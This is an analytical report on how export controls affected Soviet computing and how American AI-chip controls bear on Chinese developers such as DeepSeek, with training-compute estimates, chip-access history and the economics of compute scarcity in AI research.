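Extra time and staff can't make up for slow computers when an answer is useful for only a few seconds. A design team can wait another year for a wind-tunnel result, but a missile defence system has to calculate an incoming warhead's path before it lands. The CIA expected slow processors to limit Soviet missile defence. It also expected slow magnetic disks, which were about a decade behind, to limit large command and communications networks, which have to store and retrieve data quickly. In these uses, the elasticity of substitution between computing and other inputs is close to zero.

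The problem grew more serious in the 1980s. Western weapons were improving quickly, and the CIA saw the Soviet Union moving from proven designs to more complex ones, built in smaller numbers. The earlier approach had worked for tanks and simple missiles but was less suited to weapons whose performance depended on electronics.

Priority users suffered least. The CIA believed that important military and civilian projects that needed only a few computers had enough of them, and that all other users, including the Soviet Union's allies, faced shortages. It expected the lack of automation equipment to seriously hinder industrial modernisation and economic growth. The shortage's effect on a missile bureau is a poor guide to its effect on the economy, because the government shifted the shortage to users whose work it valued less.

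Schools were among the last to get computers. In November 1985 the CIA reported that the main part of a new Soviet computer literacy programme would not start until 1991. The Soviet software industry had almost no experience writing programs for personal computers.

### Did scarcity improve Soviet algorithms?

The claim that scarcity made Soviet scientists better at mathematics and algorithms has some serious supporters. One is JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence, which wrote a report called *Radical Computing* in 1984. According to Slashdot's *Looking Back at 1984 Report On "Radical Computing"*, JASON was puzzled that poor chips had not critically hindered Soviet space missions, missiles and computer chess. It speculated that Soviet scientists might have made breakthroughs in other methods, such as residue arithmetic and symbolic computing, which manipulates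 formulas instead of numbers.

This was a guess to explain an apparent paradox. Extra testing, larger teams and simple designs explain much of the same record without any breakthrough. The CIA's 1986 report reached nearly the opposite conclusion to JASON's. It described Soviet scientists as very strong in some traditional areas of pure mathematics but said they had made few contributions to theoretical computer science. These were in algorithms, and Soviet users had not exploited them.

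The CIA was too dismissive of Soviet contributions, some of which are now standard textbook material. In 1960 a young Moscow mathematician, Anatoly Karatsuba, found a faster way to multiply large numbers. The school method takes about n² small multiplications for two numbers of n digits, while Karatsuba's takes about n^1.585. For numbers of 1,000 digits, that is about 57,000 instead of a million. The term A in the production function represents this kind of improvement, which gets more useful work out of each operation. But Karatsuba was answering a theoretical question, because his teacher, Andrei Kolmogorov, had conjectured at a seminar that no method could beat n².

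Scarcity could more plausibly have influenced Radii Fedorenko, who worked at a Moscow institute that did calculations for the weapons and space programmes. In the early 1960s he published the first version of the multigrid method. Many physical problems, such as the flow of heat or air, require a computer to find values at thousands of points on a grid. The usual approach repeatedly improves each value using those of its neighbours, which removes small local errors quickly but corrects errors that stretch across the whole grid very slowly. Fedorenko moved the calculation to a coarser grid, where a broad error spans only a few points and is quick to remove, and then returned to the fine grid.

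On a two-dimensional grid, the work grows with the square of the number of points in the simplest version of the old approach, but only roughly in proportion to that number with multigrid, so multigrid can save a great deal of work on a large grid. Yet researchers in Israel and West Germany, who had access to better computers, did most to turn the idea into a standard tool in the 1970s. This fits the CIA's remark about Soviet algorithms that Soviet users failed to exploit.

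The best-known example in aerospace is a method that the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev published in 1962 for estimating how an object's edges scatter radio waves without fully solving the equations numerically. Lockheed's engineers used it in the 1970s to calculate the radar reflections of the aircraft that became the F-117, the first operational stealth aircraft.

Computer chess allows a rare direct comparison of Soviet and American programs. In 1966–67 a Moscow program played four games by telegraph against a Stanford program and won by three points to one. It ran on the M-2, a machine from the early 1950s, and its opponent ran on a far faster IBM 7090. The Moscow team therefore got more playing strength from each operation, but the American program had begun as a student project, and four games are a very small sample. The Moscow program's successor, Kaissa, won the first world computer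 chess championship in 1974 on a British computer. In 1977 it finished behind an American program that ran on one of the fastest machines in the world.

Admirers of the BESM-6 often repeat an anecdote that it helped to process data from the 1975 Apollo–Soyuz flight in a minute, when the Americans needed half an hour. The comparison doesn't mean much without details of what each side was calculating and how.

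The evidence therefore consists of individual cases and anecdotes, and only the chess match compares Soviet and Western teams doing the same task. The cases show that Soviet mathematicians invented some excellent algorithms, but not that Soviet users needed fewer operations than Western ones for the same result, or that the shortage led to the inventions. Several of the best examples date from around 1960, when every scientist's computer was slow and the American lead was not yet overwhelming. Russian mathematics had also been strong long before there were computers.

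There are reasons to expect only a weak response to the controls. Directed technical change depends on inventors profiting from saving a scarce input, but Soviet scientists did not sell algorithms, and the CIA thought that managers had too little reward for taking risks with new technology. A better algorithm is also worth more when it runs on more machines. The United States had 90,000 computers and the Soviet Union had 5,200, so a new method had far more potential users in the United States, and export controls could not keep it from Soviet scientists once it was published.

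Scarcity can also slow learning directly. According to the CIA's 1985 report, major American chip-makers attributed much of their progress to high production volumes, which quickly revealed the manufacturing steps that spoiled the most chips. Soviet factories made far fewer chips, so they had fewer failures to learn from.

### Soviet choices, planning and the embargo

Goodman blames the early lag mostly on Soviet decisions. Western Europe and Japan let in firms and products from the dominant American computer industry. The Soviet Union avoided them because it wanted independence in a strategic technology and saw little use for computers beyond scientific calculation. It also had no equivalent of the American firms that sold businesses cash registers and punch-card machines, and later computers.

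The Soviet military did not make better computers a priority. Goodman has little doubt that it could have had more powerful transistor machines before 1964 if it had pressed for them. The Soviet government's own limits on foreign travel kept specialists from learning as much as they could have from Western colleagues, and its secrecy kept what they did learn from spreading at home.

The attitude changed in the late 1960s with the Ryad programme, but the lag remained. The CIA's 1985 report lists many causes, most of which concern how the Soviet Union organised its economy. Design institutes were separate from factories, which sometimes had to redesign a product before they could make it. Managers cared more about meeting production quotas than about quality, and secrecy led different teams to duplicate work. Officials also worried that people would use computers for political opposition.

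Ministries also competed. The Ministry of Instrument Making produced most Soviet minicomputers and bought its chips from the Ministry of Electronics Industry. The electronics ministry then decided to make and sell its own minicomputers, which gave it a reason to keep the best components for itself. The CIA thought this could easily lead to serious conflict.

Export controls do not appear on the CIA's list of causes, and one deal suggests why. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union, unhindered by the embargo, bought a complete Japanese factory for plated-wire memory, a durable form of computer memory, with the documents needed to build more. The factory opened in Yerevan in December 1976 and could make 120 million bits a year, but in its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, under 5% of capacity. The equipment was sound, but the Soviet metals used in production were of poor quality.

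Other fields had the same weakness. The CIA concluded in 1986 that Soviet researchers led the West in several branches of laser chemistry, but that industry was slow to use their results, mainly because institutes and factories did not cooperate. Since Soviet scientists were ahead in that research, a lack of Western technology can't explain the delay.

Others, including Cappiello, give the export controls more weight than Goodman does. Goodman was writing in 1979, before the West tightened the controls in the early 1980s, and his argument about weak demand applies best to the years before 1970. Later, the Soviet Union clearly wanted Western computers, since it bought them when it could and otherwise smuggled them. The CIA thought that acquiring complete factories or detailed production methods from the West or Japan would narrow particular technology gaps, at least for a while. It also estimated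 that unrestricted access to Western supercomputer technology might halve the time the Soviet Union needed to develop its own.

That last estimate is the closest to a measurement of the controls' effect. If it is right, the controls were a major obstacle to building the most powerful computers, though not the only one. The lags also suggest that the controls mattered, since they were longest for the large machines and disks that the West guarded most closely and shortest for memory chips. But large machines are also harder to build and need more reliable parts, so the same pattern could have appeared without the controls.

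### Why the effect of the controls can't be isolated

Measuring CoCom's effect requires knowing how Soviet computing would have developed without it. There is no earlier period to compare, because CoCom started in 1949 and the first Soviet computer ran in 1951. The American farm studies could compare states that lost Mexican workers with states that had none to lose. A similar comparison between countries is difficult for CoCom because the embargoed countries were all communist and nearly all had centrally planned economies, so the effects of the controls are hard to separate from those of planning. Western European countries had neither central planning nor the embargo, and they still struggled to compete with American computer firms in their own markets. The Soviet Union would therefore probably have been behind even with free access to American technology.

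The causes also influenced one another. A government that expects foreigners to cut off its supplies has good reason to limit contact with them, so some of the isolation Goodman treats as a Soviet choice may have been a response to the embargo. Western governments, in turn, decided which exports to allow partly based on what Soviet factories could already make. The CIA suspected that Soviet boasts about computers served to make the controls seem pointless.

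The end of the embargo does not provide a test of its effects either, because CoCom relaxed its limits on computers in 1990 and 1991, just as the Soviet Union was breaking up. Wolcott follows several computer institutes through those years, when their customers, suppliers, factories and ministries were all changing at once.

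## Chinese AI developers under American chip controls

American controls on AI chips began in October 2022, when Chinese companies were already training language models on American hardware, so this case, unlike the CoCom embargo, has an earlier period for comparison. The input, training compute, is also easier to measure. It is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, and researchers can estimate it from the model's size and the amount of training text, which developers often publish. The output is capability, meaning what a model can do, and many of the same tests are used on Chinese and American models.

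Most of the argument about the controls concerns DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, which used less than a tenth of the training compute of Meta's largest model and did about as well on several tests. Some commentators concluded that the chip shortage had forced DeepSeek to become efficient.

### Which chips China could buy

The October 2022 rule stopped sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and H100, then the leading chips for training AI models. It applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips, so Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections between chips. According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), the H800 matched the H100's performance. The Commerce Department noticed its mistake within a month but did not ban the H800 until October 2023, so for a year Chinese developers could legally buy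 chips nearly as good as the banned ones.

Nvidia then offered China the H20, whose computing performance RAND puts at 6.7 times worse than the H100's. But it has plenty of fast memory, so it suits running finished models better than training new ones. The Trump administration effectively banned the H20 in April 2025 and agreed in July to let sales resume. The chairman of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party objected that the chip had already helped companies like DeepSeek rise, according to Wccftech's *House CCP Committee's Chair*.

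In December 2025 President Trump announced that he would allow sales to China of the H200, which calculates as fast as the H100 and has more memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Officials now judge each licence application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that an independent American laboratory must test the chips first, and that the presumption of refusal still applies to chips sent to China from other countries.

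Few of these chips seem to have arrived. Between December 2025 and May 2026 the Commerce Department approved 879,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips, out of 3.4 million requested, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, so the approved chips would have filled more than 400 clusters of that size. But EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped". By May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 and none had received any. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. American policy may not be the only reason. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said that China was "rejecting" the H200, according to Roy's *Nvidia H200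 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (2026).

The latest rule concerns chips in data centres outside China, which Chinese companies can rent and use over the internet. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that will provide companies based in China with more than a set amount of computing, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the threshold as the equivalent of about 750 H100s. At the speed DeepSeek got from its chips in 2024, 750 H100s would take about five months to repeat the training of V3 and about 14 months to train DeepSeek's 2026 model, V4-Pro.

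Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so as of December 2026 it is too early to see what the rule has changed.

### How DeepSeek saved computing

The parameters of a language model are the numbers it learns in training. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all of them to process every token, which is a word or part of a word. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts. Almost every layer contains 256 small networks, called experts, and a router chooses eight of them for each token. One additional expert processes every token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters, or 5.5%, for each token. It can therefore hold as much knowledge as a large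 model while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller one.

A router may send too many tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek gave each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After every training step, the system slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects which experts work on a token but not how much weight their results get, so it interferes less with learning than a penalty does.

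DeepSeek also compressed the model's attention memory. To produce the next token, a model uses numerical records of all the earlier ones, and these take up a lot of memory in a long conversation. With V3's dimensions, the standard design would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576 and reconstructs the rest when needed. Meta had already reduced this memory use more simply by letting groups of attention units share their records, so its Llama 3.1 405B model stores 2,048 numbers per token in each layer. Compression mostly makes a finished model cheaper to run and does little to reduce training compute.

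The third saving came from low-precision arithmetic. DeepSeek did most of V3's training calculations with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, and kept higher precision for the steps most sensitive to rounding errors. The chips can perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, and 8-bit numbers take half the memory. This reduces chip hours but not training compute, because the number of operations stays the same.

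DeepSeek's engineers also scheduled the work so that chips could keep calculating while they exchanged data. Of the savings, this one most closely matches the restriction, because the H800's main weakness was slow connections. But the bottleneck DeepSeek describes was in traffic between servers, which travels over a separate network that H100 owners also have to use.

### The training compute of two models from 2024

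*UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, gives the standard approximation for training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens, counting only active parameters in a mixture of experts. Each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model processes a token and four more when it learns from the result. For DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of July 2024, this gives:

DeepSeek-V3: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

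Llama 3.1 405B: 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta gives the same figure for its model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Llama therefore took about 11.5 times as much training compute as V3, and V3 did slightly better on some tests. V3 scored 75.9 to Llama's 73.3 on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and 59.1 to 51.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. The two companies may not have run the tests the same way, but any difference would be small next to the difference in compute.

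Almost all of the saving comes from using fewer active parameters, since the two companies used similar amounts of text. Meta considered a mixture of experts but chose a dense model because it expected training to be more stable. The comparison therefore partly reflects a cautious design decision by Meta, which could buy all the chips it wanted. Meta moved to mixtures of experts with Llama 4 in 2025.

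DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million H800 GPU hours, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek stated that this covered only the final run and excluded earlier research and experiments, but the figure became famous as the price of building a frontier model. It also excludes the cost of training R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. The figure is therefore not comparable to an American company's annual spending on AI, which covers much more than one training run.

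### DeepSeek V4 and other models of 2026

DeepSeek released two versions of V4 in April 2026. The larger one, V4-Pro, has more than twice as many parameters as V3 but activates only 3% of them for each token. The table applies the same formula to the figures in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 405 billion (all) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
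| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 37 of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | 13 of 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 49 of 1,600 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |

V4-Flash is the clearest evidence that DeepSeek's algorithmic efficiency improved, meaning that it needed less training compute to reach a given capability. V4-Flash took 24% less compute than V3, yet before any fine-tuning it beat V3.2, an updated version of V3, on most of the tests DeepSeek ran. V4-Pro took about three times as much compute as V3, so the improvement did not lead DeepSeek to use less compute overall. Similarly, the world burned more oil even as it used less per unit of GDP.

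The paper focuses mainly on the computation and memory needed for long documents. V4 merges the attention records of neighbouring tokens. In some layers it merges small groups and uses only the most relevant merged records, while in others it merges much larger groups and uses all of them. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% as many operations per new token as V3.2, and 10% as much attention memory. These percentages don't apply to short texts, where attention takes little computation. On those texts, V4-Pro probably needs more operations than V3.2 because it has about a third more active parameters.

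DeepSeek also began storing the experts' parameters as 4-bit numbers. This saves memory but does not speed up the arithmetic on existing chips. The paper estimates that future hardware could run these calculations a third more efficiently.

When DeepSeek released V4-Pro, it judged the model about equal to the leading Chinese open models, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 and Zhipu's GLM-5.1, at tasks that require a long series of actions. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3 in July and K3.1-Pro in November.

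Several of these newer models may have been trained on chips that China is not supposed to have. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, examined the parameters that Chinese developers had released. Training starts from random numbers generated by the chip, and their pattern depends on how many processor cores the chip has. Nvidia's Hopper chips (including the H800, H100 and H200) have 132 cores, while the newer and faster Blackwell chips have 148 or 152. Traces of the starting numbers survive training, so the researchers could search for the hardware that reproduces them.

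Six models from four companies matched Blackwell, including both versions of V4 and Kimi K3. In a search of that size, the best match expected by chance would be about eight standard deviations above the average. The best match for each of the six models was at least 49 above. The method correctly identified the hardware of all 24 models whose developers had disclosed it. It can show which chip created a model's starting values, but not whether the same kind of chip did the rest of the training, where the chip was, or whether anyone broke the law.

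Unemployment Labs estimates that training V4-Pro required 2,000–2,500 Blackwell chips for two to three months. At the speed DeepSeek reached in 2024, its old cluster of 2,048 H800s would have needed a little over five months. Blackwell chips would therefore have saved DeepSeek time, but it could probably have trained the model without them.

Other developers seem to have had no such access. The newest models that the researchers could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all matched Hopper. The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and the researchers found no trace of Nvidia hardware in it.

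### How far behind Chinese models are

DeepSeek estimates that its V4-Pro trails the best models by three to six months. On reasoning tests, V4-Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On longer practical tasks in DeepSeek's internal tests, it beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 and came close to Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic had released those two models in September and November 2025, so the gap on these tasks was about five to seven months.

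Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many benchmarks into a single index, found a similar gap over a longer period. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

A gap measured in months can stay the same while the difference in capability grows, as happened with Soviet computers. The measured gap also covers only released models, and American companies may be using better ones internally. Benchmark scores also don't account for how much computing a model uses to achieve them. DeepSeek's best results come from V4-Pro's maximum-effort mode, in which the model writes out much more reasoning before it answers. Each use of this mode therefore takes more computing, which offsets some of what DeepSeek saved in training.

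### Computing that the published figures leave out

Measuring how much capability Chinese developers get from a given amount of computing requires knowing how much they used, and the published figures leave out several sources of computing.

DeepSeek and its parent company bought a cluster of 10,000 A100s before the controls began, according to RAND, and trained V3 on H800s from the year when the controls still allowed them. News of a planned ban on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in large amounts, came out in July 2024, and the ban took effect that December. RAND thinks Chinese chip makers probably stockpiled enough in between to keep producing chips for a while. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also made at least hundreds of thousands of chip dies for the Chinese company Huawei, in violation of the controls.

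Smuggled chips are harder to count. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* reports an Epoch AI analysis which found trade figures consistent with more than $3 billion worth of advanced chips entering China through Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025. The figures don't prove that smuggling took place. At $70,000 per chip, Unemployment Labs' estimate for Blackwell, $3 billion would buy about 43,000 chips, enough for 21 clusters as large as the one that trained V3. Many of the chips were probably older and cheaper, which would make the number higher.

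Chinese companies have also rented computing abroad, which American rules largely permitted until November 2026. About 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Unemployment Labs cites. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, accused Moonshot of obtaining Blackwell servers and using more of them in Thailand.

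A developer can also save computing by training its model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. Another developer has already done the computing that produced the stronger model. German fertiliser makers similarly saved gas by importing ammonia, since part of the input was used elsewhere. Two Republican committee chairmen accused China of distillation, smuggling and remote access after a classified briefing, but the House Intelligence Committee's *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China* (2026), which contains their accusations, gave no evidence that others could check.

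Companies also routinely distill their own models. Meta used its largest Llama model to improve the smaller ones. DeepSeek trained separate V4 models for mathematics, coding and other subjects, then taught a single model to imitate them. The formula for training compute excludes this work, so the true total for V4 is higher than the figure in the table, even without any help from American models.

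### Did scarcity cause the savings?

In January 2025, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because American companies with plenty of chips had little pressure to use them well, while Chinese engineers had to look for better methods. It concluded that "scarcity fosters innovation" and that China would have both efficient methods and plenty of computing power once it could make its own advanced chips. Brookings made the argument conditional on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate.

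A week later, RAND replied to the general argument that the controls had backfired. It argued that efficiency improves all the time in AI, including at American companies, which have produced small, cheap models such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. It added that a shortage of computing limits the experiments through which developers find better methods. DeepSeek had also trained V3 on hardware that the controls had failed to stop, so RAND thought it was too early to judge the controls' effect.

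RAND's first point can be checked against the general trend. RAND reports that better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months for 12 years, a 262,000-fold reduction over 18 halvings. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the estimate for language models and gives a range of roughly five to 14 months. That range matters a great deal when comparing a single model with the trend.

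Compared with Llama, DeepSeek was far ahead of the trend. The two models came out five months apart, and at the central rate that should have cut the compute needed by about a third, but V3 used 91% less. Compared with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, V3 may have been in line with the trend. OpenAI never published GPT-4's training compute, but Epoch AI estimates it at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6.4 times as much as V3 used. Over the 21 months between the two releases, the central rate implies a 6.2-fold saving, and the range of estimates implies 2.8-fold to 18-fold. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so the saving at equal capability must have been larger than 6.4-fold, but it could still lie within that range.

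V3 was therefore unusually efficient, but the evidence that it broke with the trend rests mainly on a comparison with a dense model that used a lot of compute for its date. Part of the saving also came from following other developers. At the central rate of algorithmic progress, a developer six months behind the leader needs about 40% less training compute than the leader did, even if it invents nothing itself.

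Many of the ideas were older than the controls and came from companies that faced no shortage. Google researchers described large mixtures of experts for language in 2017. Nvidia and other American chip companies had proposed standard 8-bit formats for AI by September 2022, and Nvidia designed the H100 to use them. DeepSeek made these methods work together at a very large scale and developed a new way to compress attention memory. In Hicks's terms, this was partly the adoption of known methods and partly invention.

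RAND argues less convincingly that if a lack of computing power drove innovation, small start-ups would lead the field instead of companies that have invested heavily in AI chips. But start-ups also lack money and staff. Scarcity could also steer a company's research towards saving compute without making its models the best overall, and the theory of directed technical change predicts only that change in research.

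That theory doesn't clearly support Brookings either. A company that can't get more chips gains more from each saving in computing than the chips' market price suggests. But a company that spends $1 billion on computing saves $100 million by cutting that bill 10%, so it has a strong incentive to be efficient even when chips are plentiful. American companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders can't compare how fast the two groups have improved.

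DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that the embargo on advanced chips is the company's main constraint, and it is reasonable to believe that this affected its choice of research. But DeepSeek may have had other reasons to use computing power efficiently. It was a small company that sold its models at low prices, and compressed attention memory would have been useful with any supply of chips.

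Not all the other Chinese developers under the same controls economised on training. Alibaba trained Qwen3-8B, which has only eight billion parameters, on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* puts its training compute at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half as much as V3's, though V3 has 84 times as many parameters. Alibaba evidently thought it worthwhile to use a lot of computing once in training to get a small model that needed little to run. A general chip shortage should have made that harder to justify, unless Alibaba had enough chips for training and was shorter of chips for serving customers.

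Comparing Chinese developers with one another would be a better test than comparing DeepSeek with Meta. San compared crops that had lost different shares of their workers. The chip fingerprints allow a similar comparison, because some companies seem to have moved to Blackwell in 2026 while others stayed on Hopper. If scarcity drives efficiency, capability per unit of training compute should have risen faster since then at the companies still on Hopper. The companies that obtained Blackwell chips may also be the richest or most ambitious, so the comparison would need to account for how they performed before the switch.

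## Where the comparison with AI compute holds and where it fails

The American chip controls are only four years old, and DeepSeek's record fits several explanations, so people often use older shortages to predict the controls' effects. Those precedents are useful only to the extent that compute resembles oil, cotton or farm labour in the ways that affected the outcomes of those shortages.

### Finding efficient methods takes compute

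Designing a more fuel-efficient engine uses very little oil, so the oil shocks made fuel-saving research more valuable without making it much harder. AI developers test new methods by training models, so a chip shortage makes research into saving compute more valuable but also deprives it of an input. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI spent only 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on the final training of public models, and the rest on experiments and other training. It cites similar ratios for Chinese companies.

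The harm to research depends on how easily researchers can manage with less compute for experiments, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. This is the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour, which together improve A, the technology term in the production function. It is different from the elasticity discussed in earlier sections.

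Suppose a developer spends equal amounts on research compute and researchers, then loses nine-tenths of the compute. The CES formula gives these results:

| Elasticity between compute and research labour | Fall in research effort | Researchers needed to make up the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 54% | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.7 | 76% | No number is enough |
| 0 | 90% | No number is enough |

The value of 0.7 describes labour and capital in American manufacturing. According to Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Epoch AI cited the figure because it knew of no good estimate for AI research. At that value, even an unlimited number of researchers would restore only half of the original effort.

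The other two values roughly match the results of Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, who tried to measure the elasticity directly. They collected 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, and compared each company's research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute:

ln(research compute / employees) = σ·ln(wage / price of compute) + company effect + error

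This gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour close substitutes. Whitfill and Wu then considered the possibility that researchers need experiments on models nearly as large as the best ones, which require more compute every year. They replaced raw compute with the number of such experiments a company could run with its compute, which adds a term for training compute to the equation. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that compute and labour have to be used in fixed proportions.

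The same history can imply different elasticities of substitution between research compute and labour, depending on whether compute is measured in operations or in full-size experiments. Suppose wages double, the price of one operation falls by 90%, and the largest models grow 100-fold. Companies respond by using 100 times as much research compute per researcher. Labour is now 20 times as expensive relative to an operation, so the elasticity appears to be ln 100 / ln 20, or about 1.5. But a full-size experiment now takes 100 times as many operations, so its price has risen tenfold, or fivefold relative to wages. Companies still run the same number of these experiments per researcher, so by this measure the elasticity appears to be zero.

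The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute. A different constant ratio would not change the estimates, but if the ratio changed over time, both could be wrong, and they warn that the second could be badly wrong. The second version also has training compute on both sides of the equation, so it depends mainly on how staff numbers changed with prices. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's compute went on experiments and other training suggests a very different ratio, although the definitions may differ.

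Whitfill and Wu say their results were qualitatively similar in every check, but this is true only of the second version, which always gave an elasticity near or below zero. In the first version, calculating compute prices differently lowered the elasticity to 0.89, which would make compute and labour weak complements.

A year later, Whitfill and Wu wrote a paper with Cunningham and colleagues in which they call the 2025 findings inconclusive. They propose giving research teams random amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would advance with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

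METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, measured the cost of progress on one small task, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people compete to train a small language model quickly. Each further 1% improvement cost very roughly $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on the agents and their experiments. These results roughly indicate when humans become better value than AI agents, but they do not give an elasticity.

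There is better evidence that a shortage would not stop research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used to develop each. Half would still have been possible if no developer could have used more than eight H100 chips, or more total compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, the compute requirements of the more compute-intensive innovations doubled every year. Counting innovations also gives a small refinement the same weight as a major breakthrough, and the major breakthroughs may have saved most of the compute.

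### Some savings appear only at large scale

An AI method may save a small share of compute in a small training run and a much larger share in a large one, whereas a better boiler saves roughly the same share of fuel however many a country has. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by trying to reconstruct an earlier estimate that better methods had reduced the compute needed to train language models 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

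Researchers began with a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They removed or replaced one improvement at a time, retrained the model, and measured how much more compute it needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the changes since the LSTM, an older type of network, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so some of the improvements overlapped.

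Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. But as they grew, an early Transformer and a modern one improved at almost the same rate, so the later refinements saved a roughly constant percentage of compute.

They extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023:

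| Source of the gain by 2023 | Estimated saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing LSTMs with Transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7-fold |
| Smaller improvements combined | 2.6-fold |
| Total | About 3,360-fold |

The first two gains grow with the size of the training run and make up 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, where equal percentage savings count equally. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, a very small training run, the total gain might be only 20-fold. A developer limited to small runs would have gained much less from the same discoveries. It might also have missed them, because a method that works very well in large runs can show little benefit in a small test.

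These large figures are extrapolations. The Transformers in the scaling tests had at most 29 million parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. The LSTM trend matters most to the figures, and researchers have spent far less effort tuning LSTMs for large scale than Transformers. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two trends by 25% in either direction, the scale-dependent gains still made up most of the total. The total is 6.5 times smaller than the estimate they set out to explain, and they suggest better data or many small innovations as possible reasons for the gap.

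Cunningham and colleagues accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but they argue that a lasting shortage could change its direction. They illustrate the problem with a simple formula:

Capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 5, capability is 25. Doubling T raises capability to 100. Doubling A instead changes nothing, because there is too little compute to use the better methods. But researchers may have developed methods for large runs because companies kept building larger clusters. Under a lasting limit on compute, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups already do.

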